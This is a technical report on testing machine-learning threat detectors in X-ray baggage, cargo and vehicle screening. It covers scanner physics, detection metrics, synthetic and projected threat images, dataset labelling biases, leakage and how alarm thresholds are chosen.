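# Adversarial robustness of machine-learning threat detectors in security screening

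## How scanners flag dangerous items and what robustness means

Security screening is the inspection of bags, cargo, vehicles and people for dangerous or illegal objects. Airports, ports and border crossings do much of this work with X-ray scanners, which show the inside of a closed bag or container. Human officers still do most of the inspection (Cani, Diou et al., 2025, *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques*), but machine-learning software is taking over part of it. In this report, a detector is a learned classifier that scores a scan, or regions of it, for the presence of a threat item. A threat item is any object the officers are looking for, such as a weapon, an explosive or contraband.

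Adversarial robustness is a detector's ability to keep finding threat items when someone packs or alters them to evade it. Testing it requires an understanding of how the scanner forms an image. A smuggler can normally change only what goes into the bag, not the image's pixels, and the physics of the scanner determines how those changes appear in the image the detector receives.

### From the X-ray source to the image

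An X-ray tube sends a beam through the bag to sensors on the far side. The contents absorb or scatter part of the beam. If I₀ is the intensity that leaves the source and I the intensity that reaches a given sensor, then

I = I₀ exp(−∫ μ dx)

where μ, the attenuation coefficient, measures how strongly the material at each point weakens the beam, and the integral runs along the straight line from source to sensor. For a single uniform slab of thickness x this reduces to I₀ exp(−μx), the form that Akcay and Breckon (2020), in *Towards Automatic Threat Detection*, use in their survey of the field (their printed version has lost its minus sign).

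An X-ray beam usually crosses several objects. The sensor records only their total attenuation, −ln(I/I₀) = μ₁d₁ + μ₂d₂ + …, with one term for each object of thickness d. If one object lets through 50% of the beam and another behind it lets through 40%, the pixel shows 20%, the same as for a single denser object with 20% transmission. Swapping the two objects doesn't change the pixel value. Both objects are visible in the X-ray projection, whereas in a photograph the front one would hide the other, so the detector has to separate them using edges, outlines and context.

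Because transmitted fractions multiply, testers can insert the recorded image of a threat item into a scan of harmless contents by multiplying the two images pixel by pixel. This technique, called threat image projection, assumes that no radiation scatters from one pixel's path into another's, as Rogers, Jaccard and colleagues (2016) note in *Automated X-ray Image Analysis for Cargo Security*.

A second beam energy recovers some of the lost information. Write T₁ and T₂ for the fractions of the beam that get through at energies E₁ and E₂. For one material of thickness d, ln T₁ = −μ(E₁)d and ln T₂ = −μ(E₂)d, so

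ln T₁ / ln T₂ = μ(E₁) / μ(E₂)

and the thickness cancels. What remains depends on the material alone, which is how a dual-energy scanner can colour an image by type of material. Real scanners fall short of this ideal. As Rogers and colleagues explain, X-ray sources for cargo emit a continuous spread of energies, so the ratio drifts with thickness and engineers have to calibrate it by experiment. Where two materials overlap, the ratio is a blend of both.

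Computed tomography (CT) produces a three-dimensional image that separates objects which overlap in any one view. The scanner takes projections from many angles, and software uses them to estimate μ for each small block of volume. Officers can rotate the resulting image on the screen. According to CASRA's *Science & Security* (2019), the newsletter of a Zurich research centre for screening, CT systems detect explosives better than scanners that combine a few flat views. But CT systems are slower and much more expensive, and Cani and colleagues report that the great majority of scanners in service still produce flat images.

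### From the image to the alarm

Detectors differ in how much they report. Akcay and Breckon distinguish three types of output. Classification gives one score for the whole image, object detection draws a box around each suspected item and gives it a class and a score, and segmentation marks the item's pixels. Object detection is the most common in current screening research.

An alarm threshold turns the detector's scores into the yes-or-no answer that checkpoint staff need. If the detector finds regions with scores s₁, s₂, … and the threshold is t, the scan raises an alarm when the largest score exceeds t. Under this rule, a scan that contains a threat item counts as detected even if the region that triggered the alarm contains only something harmless at the other end of the bag. A full search of the bag may still turn up the item, but an officer who checks only the marked region may dismiss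 the alarm.

A scanner can also raise an alarm because it could not inspect a bag properly. The British text of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), which sets detailed rules for aviation security, requires explosives detection equipment to give an alarm when something in the bag prevents detection or when the equipment cannot analyse the contents. Under this rule, a failed inspection is a reason to check the bag again. A learned detector does not apply this principle unless its builders design it to.

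### Why cargo and vehicles are harder

According to Rogers and colleagues, a standard forty-foot container holds 67.6 cubic metres, roughly a thousand times as much as a cabin bag (about 0.063 cubic metres). A weapon that would fill a good part of a baggage image takes up a tiny part of a cargo image, among far more clutter. The container's size also makes CT difficult, and the higher beam energies needed to get through steel and dense goods make it harder to tell materials apart.

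Larger scans are also more likely to raise false alarms when a detector checks them in sections. Some cargo detectors use windows of 256 by 256 pixels, so an image of about 2,000 by 850 pixels takes 32 windows if they don't overlap. If each harmless window had a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, the whole scan would have a 1 − 0.999³², or about 3%, chance of raising a false alarm.

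Packing also matters. Airlines limit the size of cabin bags, and staff can ask passengers to take things out. Containers hold anything from loose goods to machinery, and unpacking one is slow and costly, but officers can compare the image with the contents the shipper declared on the manifest. Vehicles may also be carrying people. According to *Land Port Inspections* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, occupants can stay inside during a low-energy scan but generally have to get out for a high-energy one, so the choice of beam depends partly on who is in the vehicle.

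### Detection rate, false alarm rate and prevalence

The detection rate is the share of scans containing a threat item that raise an alarm. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless scans that raise one. In research papers, these are the true positive rate and the false positive rate. Prevalence is the share of all scans that contain a threat item, and it is low in ordinary traffic. For given detection and false alarm rates, the lower the prevalence, the smaller the share of alarms that come from scans containing a threat item.

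Take an invented detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%, and let it scan all 13.0 million commercial vehicles that entered the United States by land in fiscal year 2024, a count that GAO takes from the border agency. If one vehicle in 10,000 carried a threat item, the detector would raise 1,170 correct alarms and about 130,000 false ones. Roughly one alarm in 112 would be real. In general the share of alarms that are correct, which researchers call precision, is

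πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

with π for prevalence, D for the detection rate and F for the false alarm rate. Now put the same detector in a laboratory study where 24% of the images contain a threat item. That is the prevalence that Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems on human–machine*, used in an experiment with airport officers. Precision rises to about 97%, though nothing about the detector has changed. The commonest score in the research literature, mean average precision, is built from precision and so inherits this dependence on the mix of images. A high value does not tell a tester what share of threat items will raise an alarm at a checkpoint.

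Lowering the alarm threshold can raise both the detection rate and the false alarm rate, and never lowers either. Plotting the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen scan with a threat item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. However, a checkpoint operates at a single point on the curve, usually far to the left, where the false alarm rate is tolerable. Two detectors with the same area can have quite different detection rates there.

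The ROC curve depends on which threat items are tested but not on how common threats are, because the true-positive rate is calculated only from scans with threats and the false-positive rate only from scans without them. If testers packed the items without trying to evade detection, the curve describes the detector's performance only on items packed that way, and an adversary may bring different ones.

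### Who can still catch a miss

The consequences of a missed item depend on who looks at the scan. In the most cautious arrangement, the detector only draws coloured frames around suspicious regions. An officer looks at every image and can spot an item the detector missed.

The officer's second look is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because the detector's frames steer the officer's attention. Huegli and colleagues tested this with 112 professional screeners and analyzed data from 99. The screeners searched realistic baggage images using a simulated explosives detector, which in some conditions framed a harmless region while a different kind of threat lay elsewhere in the bag. These misplaced alarms led screeners to miss more of the items the researchers had chosen as hard to find, even though the screeners had been warned that alarms could be misplaced and had practiced on 66 images. The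 experiment shows that the effect exists, but because the alarms were staged, it cannot show how often the effect occurs at real checkpoints.

As one remedy, the researchers propose sending every bag that triggers an alarm straight to a second search, without an officer judging the alarm on screen. CASRA reports that some but not all countries do this. The researchers call it "automated decision", which can be confusing because the machine only selects bags to search and does not clear any.

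Automatic clearing goes further by letting the detector release some scans, typically those with very low scores, while officers look at the rest, including scans that raised no alarm. Rogers and colleagues describe a related idea for ports, in which a fast scanner images every container and software helps choose which ones officers inspect. Nobody looks at the image of a container that the system releases, so if it holds a threat item, only a check that does not rely on the image can find it, such as intelligence about the shipment or a random search.

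Under image on alarm only, staff see a scan only if the detector raises an alarm. European airports are now allowed to work this way with some equipment. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023) requires a screener to view every image from ordinary X-ray equipment, but for explosives detection equipment it allows software for "automated prohibited items detection" to analyse the image instead. Screeners then resolve the software's alarms. In April 2026 the trade press reported that one such product, from Smiths Detection, had won European certification for alarm-only work after national approvals in the Netherlands and Germany (Bielby, 2026). According to an Airport Industry-News article on the same manufacturer's software, the practice has already run successfully for years in hold baggage screening.

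A little algebra shows what is at stake. Let r be the probability that staff act on a correct alarm, h the probability that an officer spots a threat item the detector has missed, and c the share of missed items whose scans no officer sees. The probability of stopping a threat item at this stage is

Dr + (1 − D)(1 − c)h

The value of c is 0 when the detector acts as adviser, 1 under image on alarm only, and somewhere in between under automatic clearing. Suppose, using invented values, that D is 90%, r is 95% and h is 60%. The adviser arrangement then stops 91.5% of threat items and image on alarm only stops 85.5%, a gap that an airport might accept in return for faster queues. Now suppose an adversary finds a way to push D down to 20%. The adviser arrangement still stops 67%, assuming that the trick does not also hide the item from the officer, which would have to be tested. Image on alarm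 only stops 19%, which is worryingly low even without testing that assumption.

Land borders have a further safeguard. In the US procedure that GAO describes, officers in a command centre review the image before the vehicle reaches the inspection booth. The officer at the booth then questions the driver as usual and can order a search regardless of what the image review found.

### Three demands that go by the name of robustness

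Engineers call a detector robust when it tolerates noise. Two scans of the same object never match exactly, because photon counts fluctuate, the source flickers and, in a mobile cargo scanner, the sensors wobble as the scanner moves. Some of this noise can be corrected before the image reaches the detector. Rogers and colleagues review work in which a correction method removed 70% of the image error due to wobble. Testers measure how well a detector tolerates the remaining noise by scanning the same object repeatedly, or by adding random noise, and checking how often the alarm persists.

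Robustness also means tolerance of distribution shift, a difference between the scans a detector was trained on and those it processes in use. A new scanner model or a holiday season that changes what people pack can cause such a shift. Cani and colleagues list a public dataset, EDS, with 14,219 images collected on three scanners so that researchers could train a detector on scans from one machine and test it on scans from another.

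Resistance to an adversary differs from resistance to random noise or seasonal change because someone deliberately chooses the input to make the detector fail. Tests for noise and seasonal change therefore average over the scans that chance or ordinary traffic supplies, while tests of adversarial robustness look for the worst case. An adversarial test starts from a threat model, a statement of what the assumed adversary wants, knows and can change. The robust detection rate is the share of threat items that the detector finds under every change the threat model allows, so an item counts as missed if even one of those changes hides it.

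Suppose a threat item can lie in a bag in 1,000 different ways, all equally likely when nobody is trying to evade the detector. The detector always raises an alarm for 999 of them and always misses the other one. If these results stay the same when the scans are noisier or come from a different scanner at another airport, the detection rate is 99.9% in tests of either change. An adversary who learns which arrangement the detector misses will use it every time, and the detection rate against him is zero. If the threat model lets him choose freely among the 1,000, the robust detection rate for this item is also zero. A tester who tried 300 arrangements at random would have only about one chance in four of finding the one the detector misses.

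Aviation law has a requirement of this stricter kind. The British text of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* requires that detection by explosives detection equipment be "independent of the shape, position or orientation of the explosive material". Read literally, this covers every shape and position, but a laboratory can test only some of them.

### Two meanings of certification

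A mathematical certificate is a proof that a detector's output cannot change within a stated set of input changes. For example, it might establish that a given scan will still raise an alarm if every pixel value shifts by up to some small amount, in any combination. The proof covers every change in the set, not just a tested sample, so no adversary limited to those changes can alter the output. It gives no assurance about other changes. Moving an object inside a bag can alter thousands of pixels by large amounts, so a certificate about small pixel changes may have little bearing on what a smuggler can do. A certificate also doesn't show that the output is correct. If a detector wrongly passes a scan, it is sometimes possible to prove that it would still pass the scan after any change in the set.

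Official certification is an authority's finding that equipment or software met its detection standard in a test. In the European Union, the European Commission generally requires new equipment to have an "EU Stamp", or the status of one pending, before it is installed. Since 2023, its list has included software that detects prohibited items. National laboratories run tests under the Common Evaluation Process of the European Civil Aviation Conference, an intergovernmental body. Testing can be slow. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) postponed by at least a year a deadline for new algorithms in trace detectors, which analyse residues and produce no images, because the laboratories had not finished.

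Such a test uses real equipment, so it covers things that a proof about pixels leaves out, including the scanner itself. The certification Bielby reported applies to the software together with a named scanner model. But that certification rests on a finite number of trials, so an untried arrangement might still get through. A detector can have either kind of certificate without the other.

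## Where labelled scans come from and how they mislead

To measure a detection rate, a tester needs scans that definitely contain a threat item, and ordinary traffic supplies very few. SIXray, a public collection of baggage scans, has 1,059,231 images. According to *Trainable Structure Tensors for Autonomous Baggage Threat Detection Under Extreme Occlusion* (2020), only 8,929 of them (0.84%) show any of the items its makers listed, which include wrenches and pliers as well as guns. Testers therefore pack threat items themselves, insert recorded images of them into harmless scans, simulate them on a computer, or reuse scans of items that officers seized. Each method produces the label, the record of what a scan contains, in a different way and leads to different errors in it.

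### Staged scans

To make a staged scan, a team packs a threat item, or a harmless imitation of one, and runs it through the scanner. The label comes from the packing list, so it is correct even when nobody labelling the scan by eye could spot the item.

A staged set is weak because it contains only the arrangements its makers thought of, packed in whatever bags they had available. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dual-view X-ray Detection*, collected their scans at working transport hubs because artificial scans differ from real ones in how often each kind of item appears and in what lies beside it.

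Staged scans can also differ from ordinary ones in ways unrelated to the threat item. If every scan with a threat item comes from one week of staging, and every harmless scan comes from ordinary traffic, a detector can score well by recognising the staging team's suitcases. Testers can guard against this by scanning each staged bag twice, once with the item and once without.

Staging threats is practical for bags but harder for cargo. Counter-IED Report's *A Benchmark Dataset for Concealed Improvised Explosive Device Detection* describes an open set of 17,360 staged baggage images. For cargo, Jaccard, Rogers and colleagues (2016) call the imaging of staged smuggling attempts "prohibitively costly and time-consuming" in *Automated detection of smuggled high-risk security threats using Deep Learning*. In 2022, Krofcheck, John and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research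 centre, worked with 387 staged images of tractor-trailers and only two kinds of target item in *Synthetic threat injection using digital twin informed augmentation*.

### Threat image projection

Threat image projection produces many threat scans from a small number of recorded items. Jaccard and colleagues crop a patch around the item from a scan of it and mark the item's pixels by hand to make a mask. They then divide the patch by the average brightness of the pixels outside the mask, which removes the effect of whatever stood behind or around the item. This gives the fraction of the beam that the item alone lets through at each pixel. Finally, they multiply those fractions into a harmless scan, pixel by pixel.

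Suppose the item was scanned against a support that passes 0.8 of the beam, and a pixel on the item reads 0.4. Dividing 0.4 by 0.8 gives 0.5 for the item alone. If the contents of the harmless bag pass 0.4 of the beam at the chosen spot, the new pixel should read 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Without the division, it would read 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, because the item's value would still include the support's effect on the beam.

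Wen, Gao and colleagues (2026) build their synthetic scans in *OneFocus* by adding attenuations instead, which gives the same result. They warn against Mixup, a common method of combining photographs, because it adds the brightnesses of two images, which is physically incorrect.

Some projection methods blend images instead of multiplying transmissions. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Bhowmik, Wang and colleagues (2019) blended images of threat items into baggage scans at a fixed transparency, with 90% of each pixel coming from the item and 10% from the bag. Applied to the transmissions above, that rule gives 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.49, so the bag would look more transparent with the item in it than without. Their composites are hard to tell from real scans by eye, but testing how a detector copes with overlapping objects requires the overlap to be right.

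*Threat Image Projection (TIP) into X-ray images of cargo containers* (2016), a companion paper from Rogers and Jaccard's group, compared real threat images with ones projected by proper multiplication and found "no significant qualitative or quantitative difference". That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the two are equivalent. A comparison can miss a small, consistent flaw that a detector picks up after training on tens of thousands of projected scans.

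The companion paper also describes ways to vary each projected item. The software can shift, rotate, magnify or partly obscure the item, add noise, change the brightness, and alter the item's volume and density. The group derived these changes from the way a cargo scanner forms its image, and they are meant to make the detector learn features that survive them. They help with the kinds of variation the researchers modelled, but they cannot supply a type of item that is missing from the library.

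Baggage screeners at many airports see projected images every day, because airports use them to keep screeners alert and measure their performance. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 projected images from the airport's own machines. After correcting for how they had sampled the images, they found that 24% showed artefacts, in which the item seemed to pass through another object or lay at an implausible angle among the other contents. The screeners judged 26% to show an unrealistic scenario, such as an item where no terrorist would hide it, and 34% had at least one of the two faults. The share with a fault was 8% when the software had projected the item onto a bag or suitcase, and 65% for loose belongings in a tray.

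Hardly any of the screeners complained about colour, size, resolution or edges, but a detector works on pixel values, where a faint seam or a mismatch in noise might be enough to separate projected scans from untouched ones. Jaccard and colleagues took 100,000 scans of ordinary cargo and projected threat items into half of them. They left the other half untouched, so any trace of the projection would mark out the scans with threat items. They built the test scans in the same way, so such a trace would raise the detector's score. Their best detector had a false alarm rate of about 6% at a detection rate of 90%, and a tester should repeat the measurement on staged scans before relying on those figures. Another safeguard is to project harmless objects into the harmless scans, so that both halves carry the same traces.

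Two studies used scans of real items to test whether projected scans are good training material. Bhowmik and colleagues trained one detector on real scans, which reached a mean average precision of 0.88, and an identical one on projected scans, which reached 0.78. The drop was largest for knives, from 0.85 to 0.66. Training on a half-and-half mixture gave 0.81, but the mixture was no larger than the original set, so the projected scans had replaced real ones.

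Krofcheck and colleagues added projected examples to the real scans, doubling the number of training examples of each target item. The average score across six detectors fell by 0.03 for one target and 0.07 for the other, and they report that neither change was statistically significant. But all six detectors did slightly worse on the first target, and a test comparing each detector with and without the projected examples would have been more sensitive to that pattern than their comparison of group averages. However, all six were tested on the same few dozen images, so the pattern may be a quirk of those images. The researchers suspect that the projected examples helped the detectors generalise but made them slightly worse on familiar scenes, though they did not test this.

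### Simulated scans

Simulation replaces the recorded item with a computed one. In one method Rogers and colleagues review, researchers model how X-ray photons pass through a threat item and how the scanner's sensors respond, then multiply the result into a real cargo scan. The label is exact to the pixel, and nobody has to obtain the item. The errors come from the physics the model leaves out and from the modeller's choice of what to simulate.

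A simpler simulation can improve projection. Krofcheck and colleagues built a scale model of a vehicle scanner in Unity, software for making video games, and traced straight rays from the source through an object to the sensors. An object's shadow changes size with its distance from the source and, to a lesser extent, with its rotation. A projection program that accounts for these changes can resize a recorded item to fit its new position. Straight rays give only a first approximation, since real photons also scatter.

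Inserting a threat into a CT scan is harder because the item has to fit into a three-dimensional volume. Dense metal also leaves streaks across a reconstructed scan, and a convincing insertion has to include them. *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection (TIP)* (2020) proposes a design for CT volumes and draws on earlier work that generated such streaks artificially.

In July 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) announced a set of 250 synthetic CT scans of carry-on bags. The company Cignal generated them to resemble output from the newest scanners used by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport checkpoints. A DHS official explains in HSToday's *DHS Science and Technology Directorate Launches Synthetic Baggage Image Tool* that developers previously had only a limited number of curated bag images to train on, and had to pass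 a vetting process to see them. The new scans are available from Cignal on request.

A spokesperson quoted in FedScoop's *DHS taps dataset of baggage images to improve TSA scans* said synthetic data can support testing and evaluation as well as development. Realism matters more for testing, because a detector that finds every item in simulated bags may still miss items in real ones. Cignal (2022) said it would validate the accuracy and realism of its synthetic CT data, but the 2026 announcement gives no validation results.

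### Labels that people and software add afterwards

The largest recent public datasets consist mainly of scans from working checkpoints, which people or software labelled later. They are LDXray, by Tao and colleagues; MMXray, by Wen and colleagues, which pairs each image with a written description; and XSeg, by Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), which marks the pixels of each item.

| Set | Size | Where the scans come from | How the labels were made |
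|---|---|---|---|
| LDXray (Tao and colleagues) | 146,997 pairs of views, 353,646 boxes, 12 categories | Transport hubs, not named | Professional inspectors drew boxes and a second inspector checked each one |
| XSeg (Gao and colleagues) | 98,644 images, 295,932 masks, 30 categories | Airports, subway stations and parcel centres, plus three older public sets | Software drafted masks and security experts corrected them |
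| MMXray (Wen and colleagues) | 52,124 image-caption pairs, 28 categories | Airports, subway stations and parcel sites, plus 3,000 synthetic images | Language models drafted captions and people reviewed them |

An inspector can only draw a box around something visible, and any item he overlooks stays in the set as harmless content. The scoring then counts a false alarm against a detector that finds the item and no error against one that misses it. Labels made by eye therefore omit the best-hidden items, which matter most in a test of robustness. LDXray, for example, has two views of every bag, but the second has no boxes because the inspectors found it too hard to label.

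LDXray's categories also limit its use. They are phones, laptops, tablets, portable chargers, several kinds of liquid, lighters and umbrellas, with no weapons or explosives. Phones account for 43% of the boxes. The inspectors asked passengers for consent and deleted the image if a passenger refused, which anyone carrying something illegal had a reason to do.

To label XSeg, Gao and colleagues trained a version of SAM, a general-purpose program for outlining objects, to draft masks. Experts corrected the first 10,000, the team retrained the program on the corrections, and they repeated the cycle five times. This saves a lot of work, but a detector built on SAM may match the masks partly because SAM drafted them. The detector that Gao and colleagues present as the best performer on XSeg is built on SAM. XSeg also has exactly three times as many masks as images. Real bags are unlikely to produce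 such an even ratio, so a tester should find out what the mask figure counts before using it as a number of objects.

To build XSeg, Gao and colleagues started with about 150,000 images and removed roughly a third, using filters for low resolution, odd proportions and noise. A checkpoint cannot discard its noisy scans, so a detection rate on XSeg may overstate how well the detector would perform there. Wen and colleagues balanced MMXray so that each category appears about equally often, unlike in ordinary traffic. This suits training but skews scores such as mean average precision.

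All three sets cover baggage and parcels. Their makers' comparison tables together list more than a dozen other sets, none of which covers cargo containers or vehicles. Such images exist, but outsiders have trouble getting them. A European research project called ACXIS produced a reference collection of cargo scans for customs authorities, described in *Improving customs' border control by creating a reference database* (2017), and Jaccard and colleagues used a proprietary library of threat items. In *Development of Unrestricted Datasets and Requirements*, a presentation from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Martz and Glenn (2023) say that US Customs and Border Protection does not release scans for open development by third parties. They suggest substitutes such as scanning containers on a generic imaging system, scanning cargo at reduced scale, or adding items to existing scans. A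 public cargo set may exist outside those tables, but a tester who wants one will probably have to make it.

### Seizure records and selective labelling

Seizure records provide labels that are about as reliable as labels can be, because an officer opened each vehicle and found the item. But nobody knows what was in the vehicles that officers did not search.

Suppose a border crossing tries out a detector without showing its alarms to the officers, and 100 vehicles carry contraband during the trial. Officers search 40 of them and find it every time. The detector had flagged 38 of those 40. It had also flagged 30 of the other 60, but officers didn't search those vehicles, so there is no record that they carried anything. The detection rate calculated from the records is 38/40, or 95%, but the true rate is (38 + 30)/100, or 68%.

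In general, if officers search a share s of the carriers, the true detection rate is

D = s·D_searched + (1 − s)·D_unsearched

and the records reveal only D_searched. In the example this is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.68. Even a tester who somehow knew that there had been 60 more carriers could say only that the detection rate lay between 38% and 98%.

The two rates differ because officers do not choose vehicles at random. A badly hidden item may prompt both a search and an alarm, while a well-hidden one gets past both. According to Jaccard and colleagues, risk analysis and intelligence reports also guide cargo inspections, so the records over-represent the kinds of shipment that officers already suspect. Selection can begin before the scan. Krofcheck and colleagues wrote that roughly 5% of vehicles entering the United States were scanned at the time.

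The bias is complete under "image on alarm only" screening if staff search only what has raised an alarm. Every recorded find then follows an alarm, so the records show a detection rate of 100% however many items the detector misses. Retraining on those records makes the problem worse, because the detector gets more examples of what it already finds and none of what it misses, including anything carried by an adversary who has learned to evade it.

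Random searches remedy this by giving testers a representative sample of carriers. If officers search one vehicle in ten regardless of the image, they can expect to search about 10 of the 100 carriers, of which the detector will have flagged about 7. This is a lot of work for few finds. Testers can also combine random and targeted searches if officers record each vehicle's chance of being searched. Testers then count a find from a vehicle with a one-in-ten chance ten times, because it also represents about nine similar carriers that officers did not search. This weighting cannot correct for groups of vehicles that officers never search or for items that searches miss.

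Harmless labels have the same gap. Jaccard and colleagues treated their stream-of-commerce scans as free of threat items, as researchers generally must. If one scan in 10,000 did contain a threat, 50,000 scans would include about five that were mislabelled. At a false alarm rate of 6%, the 50,000 scans would produce about 3,000 alarms, so five mislabelled scans would barely change the measured rate. They would distort it only if the false alarm rate fell close to the proportion of scans that were mislabelled.

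### Leakage and how to split the scans

Even with correct labels, a test can mislead if information from the test scans has passed into training, which is called leakage. In screening, this can happen when the same physical item appears in both training and test scans. The detector may then learn to find one particular knife, so its detection rate would be a poor guide to how well it detects other knives.

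Projecting threat images into scans makes it easy to test a detector by accident on threats it saw in training. Jaccard and colleagues projected about 700 threat images into 50,000 scans, so each image appeared about 71 times on average. If they had shuffled the scans and set aside a quarter for testing, practically every threat image in the test set would also have appeared in training. They avoided this by letting no threat image or background scan appear in both sets. A stricter rule would keep all images of the same physical object in one set, because the 700 images include different poses, and two poses of one object could still be split between training and testing.

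Other studies were less strict. In Krofcheck and colleagues' experiment, the same two targets appear in both the training and test images, so the scores measure how well a detector finds those targets in other vehicles. Bhowmik and colleagues divided their real scans so that each part had a similar mix of categories, but they do not mention keeping each object in only one part. If the same guns and knives appeared in both parts, the detector trained on real scans had the advantage of familiarity with those objects, which may explain some of the gap between 0.88 and 0.78.

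Scans from one checkpoint also share the same trays, regular travellers and staff habits, and each scanner has its own colours and noise. Gao and colleagues show that luggage in one public dataset has visibly different colours from luggage in two others. A detector trained on scans from a site learns some of these features, and testing it at the same site will not show how much it relies on them.

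The solution is to hold out whole items, sites and scanners, but this uses up data quickly. If 100 items are each scanned once at each of five sites, with a different scanner at every site, there are 500 scans. A tester who sets aside 20 items and one site can train the detector on the other 80 items at the other four sites, which gives 320 scans. The strict test uses only the 20 scans of new items at the new site. The remaining 160 scans are still useful. Half show familiar items at the new site and half show new items at familiar sites, so comparing the detector's results on the two halves suggests whether it struggles more with the item or with the surroundings. To separate the effect of the site from that of the scanner, the tester would need to move a scanner or find two sites that use the same model.

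Public sets can also share scans. XSeg contains images from three older collections, and Gao and colleagues kept the original division of those collections into training and test scans. If someone trains a detector on all of an older collection, including its test scans, and then tests it on XSeg, some of the test scans will be ones it was trained on. XSeg's own division also needs checking. Its training, validation and test parts add up to 102,272 images, 3,628 more than the stated total. This may be a misprint, or some images may be in two parts.

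### Keeping the test scans secret

Withholding the test scans is one way to stop developers from training on them. Even developers who never train on a public test set can overfit to it by trying many versions of a detector and keeping the one that scores best.

Another reason to keep test scans secret is that they show which items an authority looks for and how it expects people to hide them. With the scans and a copy of the detector, an adversary could work out which arrangements the detector misses without risking a trip through a checkpoint. As a mild precaution, Jaccard and colleagues wrote "small metallic threats" instead of naming the items, so that a keyword search would not easily lead malicious readers to their results.

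Errors are harder to find in a secret dataset. Anyone can add up the parts of XSeg and see that the total is wrong, or check whether the same object appears on both sides of a split. With a secret set, outsiders have to trust that the owner made these checks. They also cannot tell whether a high detection rate reflects a good detector or easy scans, and two laboratories with different secret sets cannot compare their results. Independent checking matters more when the owner is the company that sells the detector than when it is a government laboratory with no stake in the result.

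A compromise is to run outsiders' detectors where the scans are kept. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DHS explores cloud data platform for open architecture security screening systems*, DHS was considering in July 2026 a central store of scans from test systems and working checkpoints, and a controlled environment for developing and testing detectors. Under such an arrangement, outsiders could submit a detector and receive its scores without holding the scans. The owner would need to limit the number of submissions, because every score reveals a little about the test set, and a developer could use repeated submissions to tune a detector to the scores alone. Independent auditors would still need access to the scans, because scores don't show which labels are wrong or which items are duplicated.

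## Choosing and testing an alarm threshold

Choosing an alarm threshold means deciding how many false alarms to accept for each threat item found. In a million scans with 10 threat items, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate raises 9 correct alarms and about 50,000 false ones, so roughly one alarm in 5,600 is real.

A prevalence of 10 in a million is a reasonable order of magnitude for guns. According to TSA (2025), US checkpoint officers found 7.4 firearms for every million people they screened in 2024. That rate excludes the firearms they missed and is per person rather than per scan. The prevalence of bombs is presumably far lower.

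Raising the detection rate barely increases the share of alarms that are real. Even if the detector found all 10 items, only one alarm in 5,000 would be real. For half the alarms to be real at a detection rate of 90%, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 9 in a million. If an officer needs two minutes to clear each false alarm, clearing 50,000 of them takes nearly 1,700 hours. Whether finding 9 items justifies that time depends on what the items are.

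### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

The expected-cost rule puts the question in numbers. Let M be the cost of missing a threat item and A the cost of a false alarm. With π for prevalence and D(t) and F(t) for the detection and false alarm rates at threshold t, the average cost of errors per scan is

π(1 − D(t))M + (1 − π)F(t)A

Lowering the threshold slightly raises the detection rate by some amount ΔD and the false alarm rate by ΔF. This saves πMΔD in misses and adds (1 − π)AΔF in false alarms, so it pays as long as

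ΔD/ΔF > (1 − π)A / (πM)

For well-behaved scores, the best threshold is where the two sides are equal. The left side is the slope of the ROC curve. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) explains that this slope is also the likelihood ratio at the threshold, which is how many times more probable that score is for a scan with a threat item than for a harmless one.

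Their example is breast cancer screening. A more lenient threshold might raise detections from 80 to 95 per 100 cancers and false alarms from 20 to 50 per 100 healthy women. The slope between the two thresholds is 15/30, or 0.5. If one woman in 100 has cancer, the change is worthwhile only if missing a cancer is at least 198 times as bad as a false alarm.

The result is very sensitive to the inputs. Suppose that harmless scans have normally distributed scores with mean 0, that scans with threat items have normally distributed scores with mean 3, and that both have a standard deviation of 1. With a prevalence of 10 in a million, the rule gives these thresholds:

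| Cost of one miss | Best threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 false alarms | 2.27 | 77% | 1.2% |
| 100,000 false alarms | 1.50 | 93% | 6.7% |
| 1,000,000 false alarms | 0.73 | 99% | 23% |

A tenfold change in prevalence has practically the same effect on the threshold as a tenfold change in the loss assigned to a missed threat, because the rule multiplies the two.

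People can reasonably disagree about both. In *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, Scurich, John and Burns (2022) apply the rule to a different decision (which air passengers should get lighter screening) and call the acceptable trade-off "an inherently subjective value judgment". The cost of a miss also varies between threat items. In *Analysis of the Frequency and Detectability of Objects Resembling Nuclear/Radiological Threats*, Henderson (2019) cites estimates of more than $1 trillion for a nuclear explosion in a major US port and up to tens of billions for a "dirty bomb", while a missed pocket knife usually costs nothing. A detector that looks for several kinds of item therefore has no single value of M, and an average would depend on how often each kind turns up.

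The prevalence, π, is no easier to agree on. The number of threats found gives only a lower limit, and the true prevalence depends partly on the screening itself. If a good detector deters smugglers, prevalence falls and the rule gives a higher threshold, which might bring the smugglers back. The rule doesn't account for this effect because it treats π as independent of the threshold.

Authorities can avoid stating costs by fixing one of the two error rates and accepting the resulting value of the other, an option Scurich and colleagues also describe. In cargo screening, the number of searches a port can manage often sets the limit. According to Henderson, security schemes have typically tried to flag no more than about 2% of containers. The United States receives about 50,000 containers a day, so even 2% would mean 1,000 further inspections daily.

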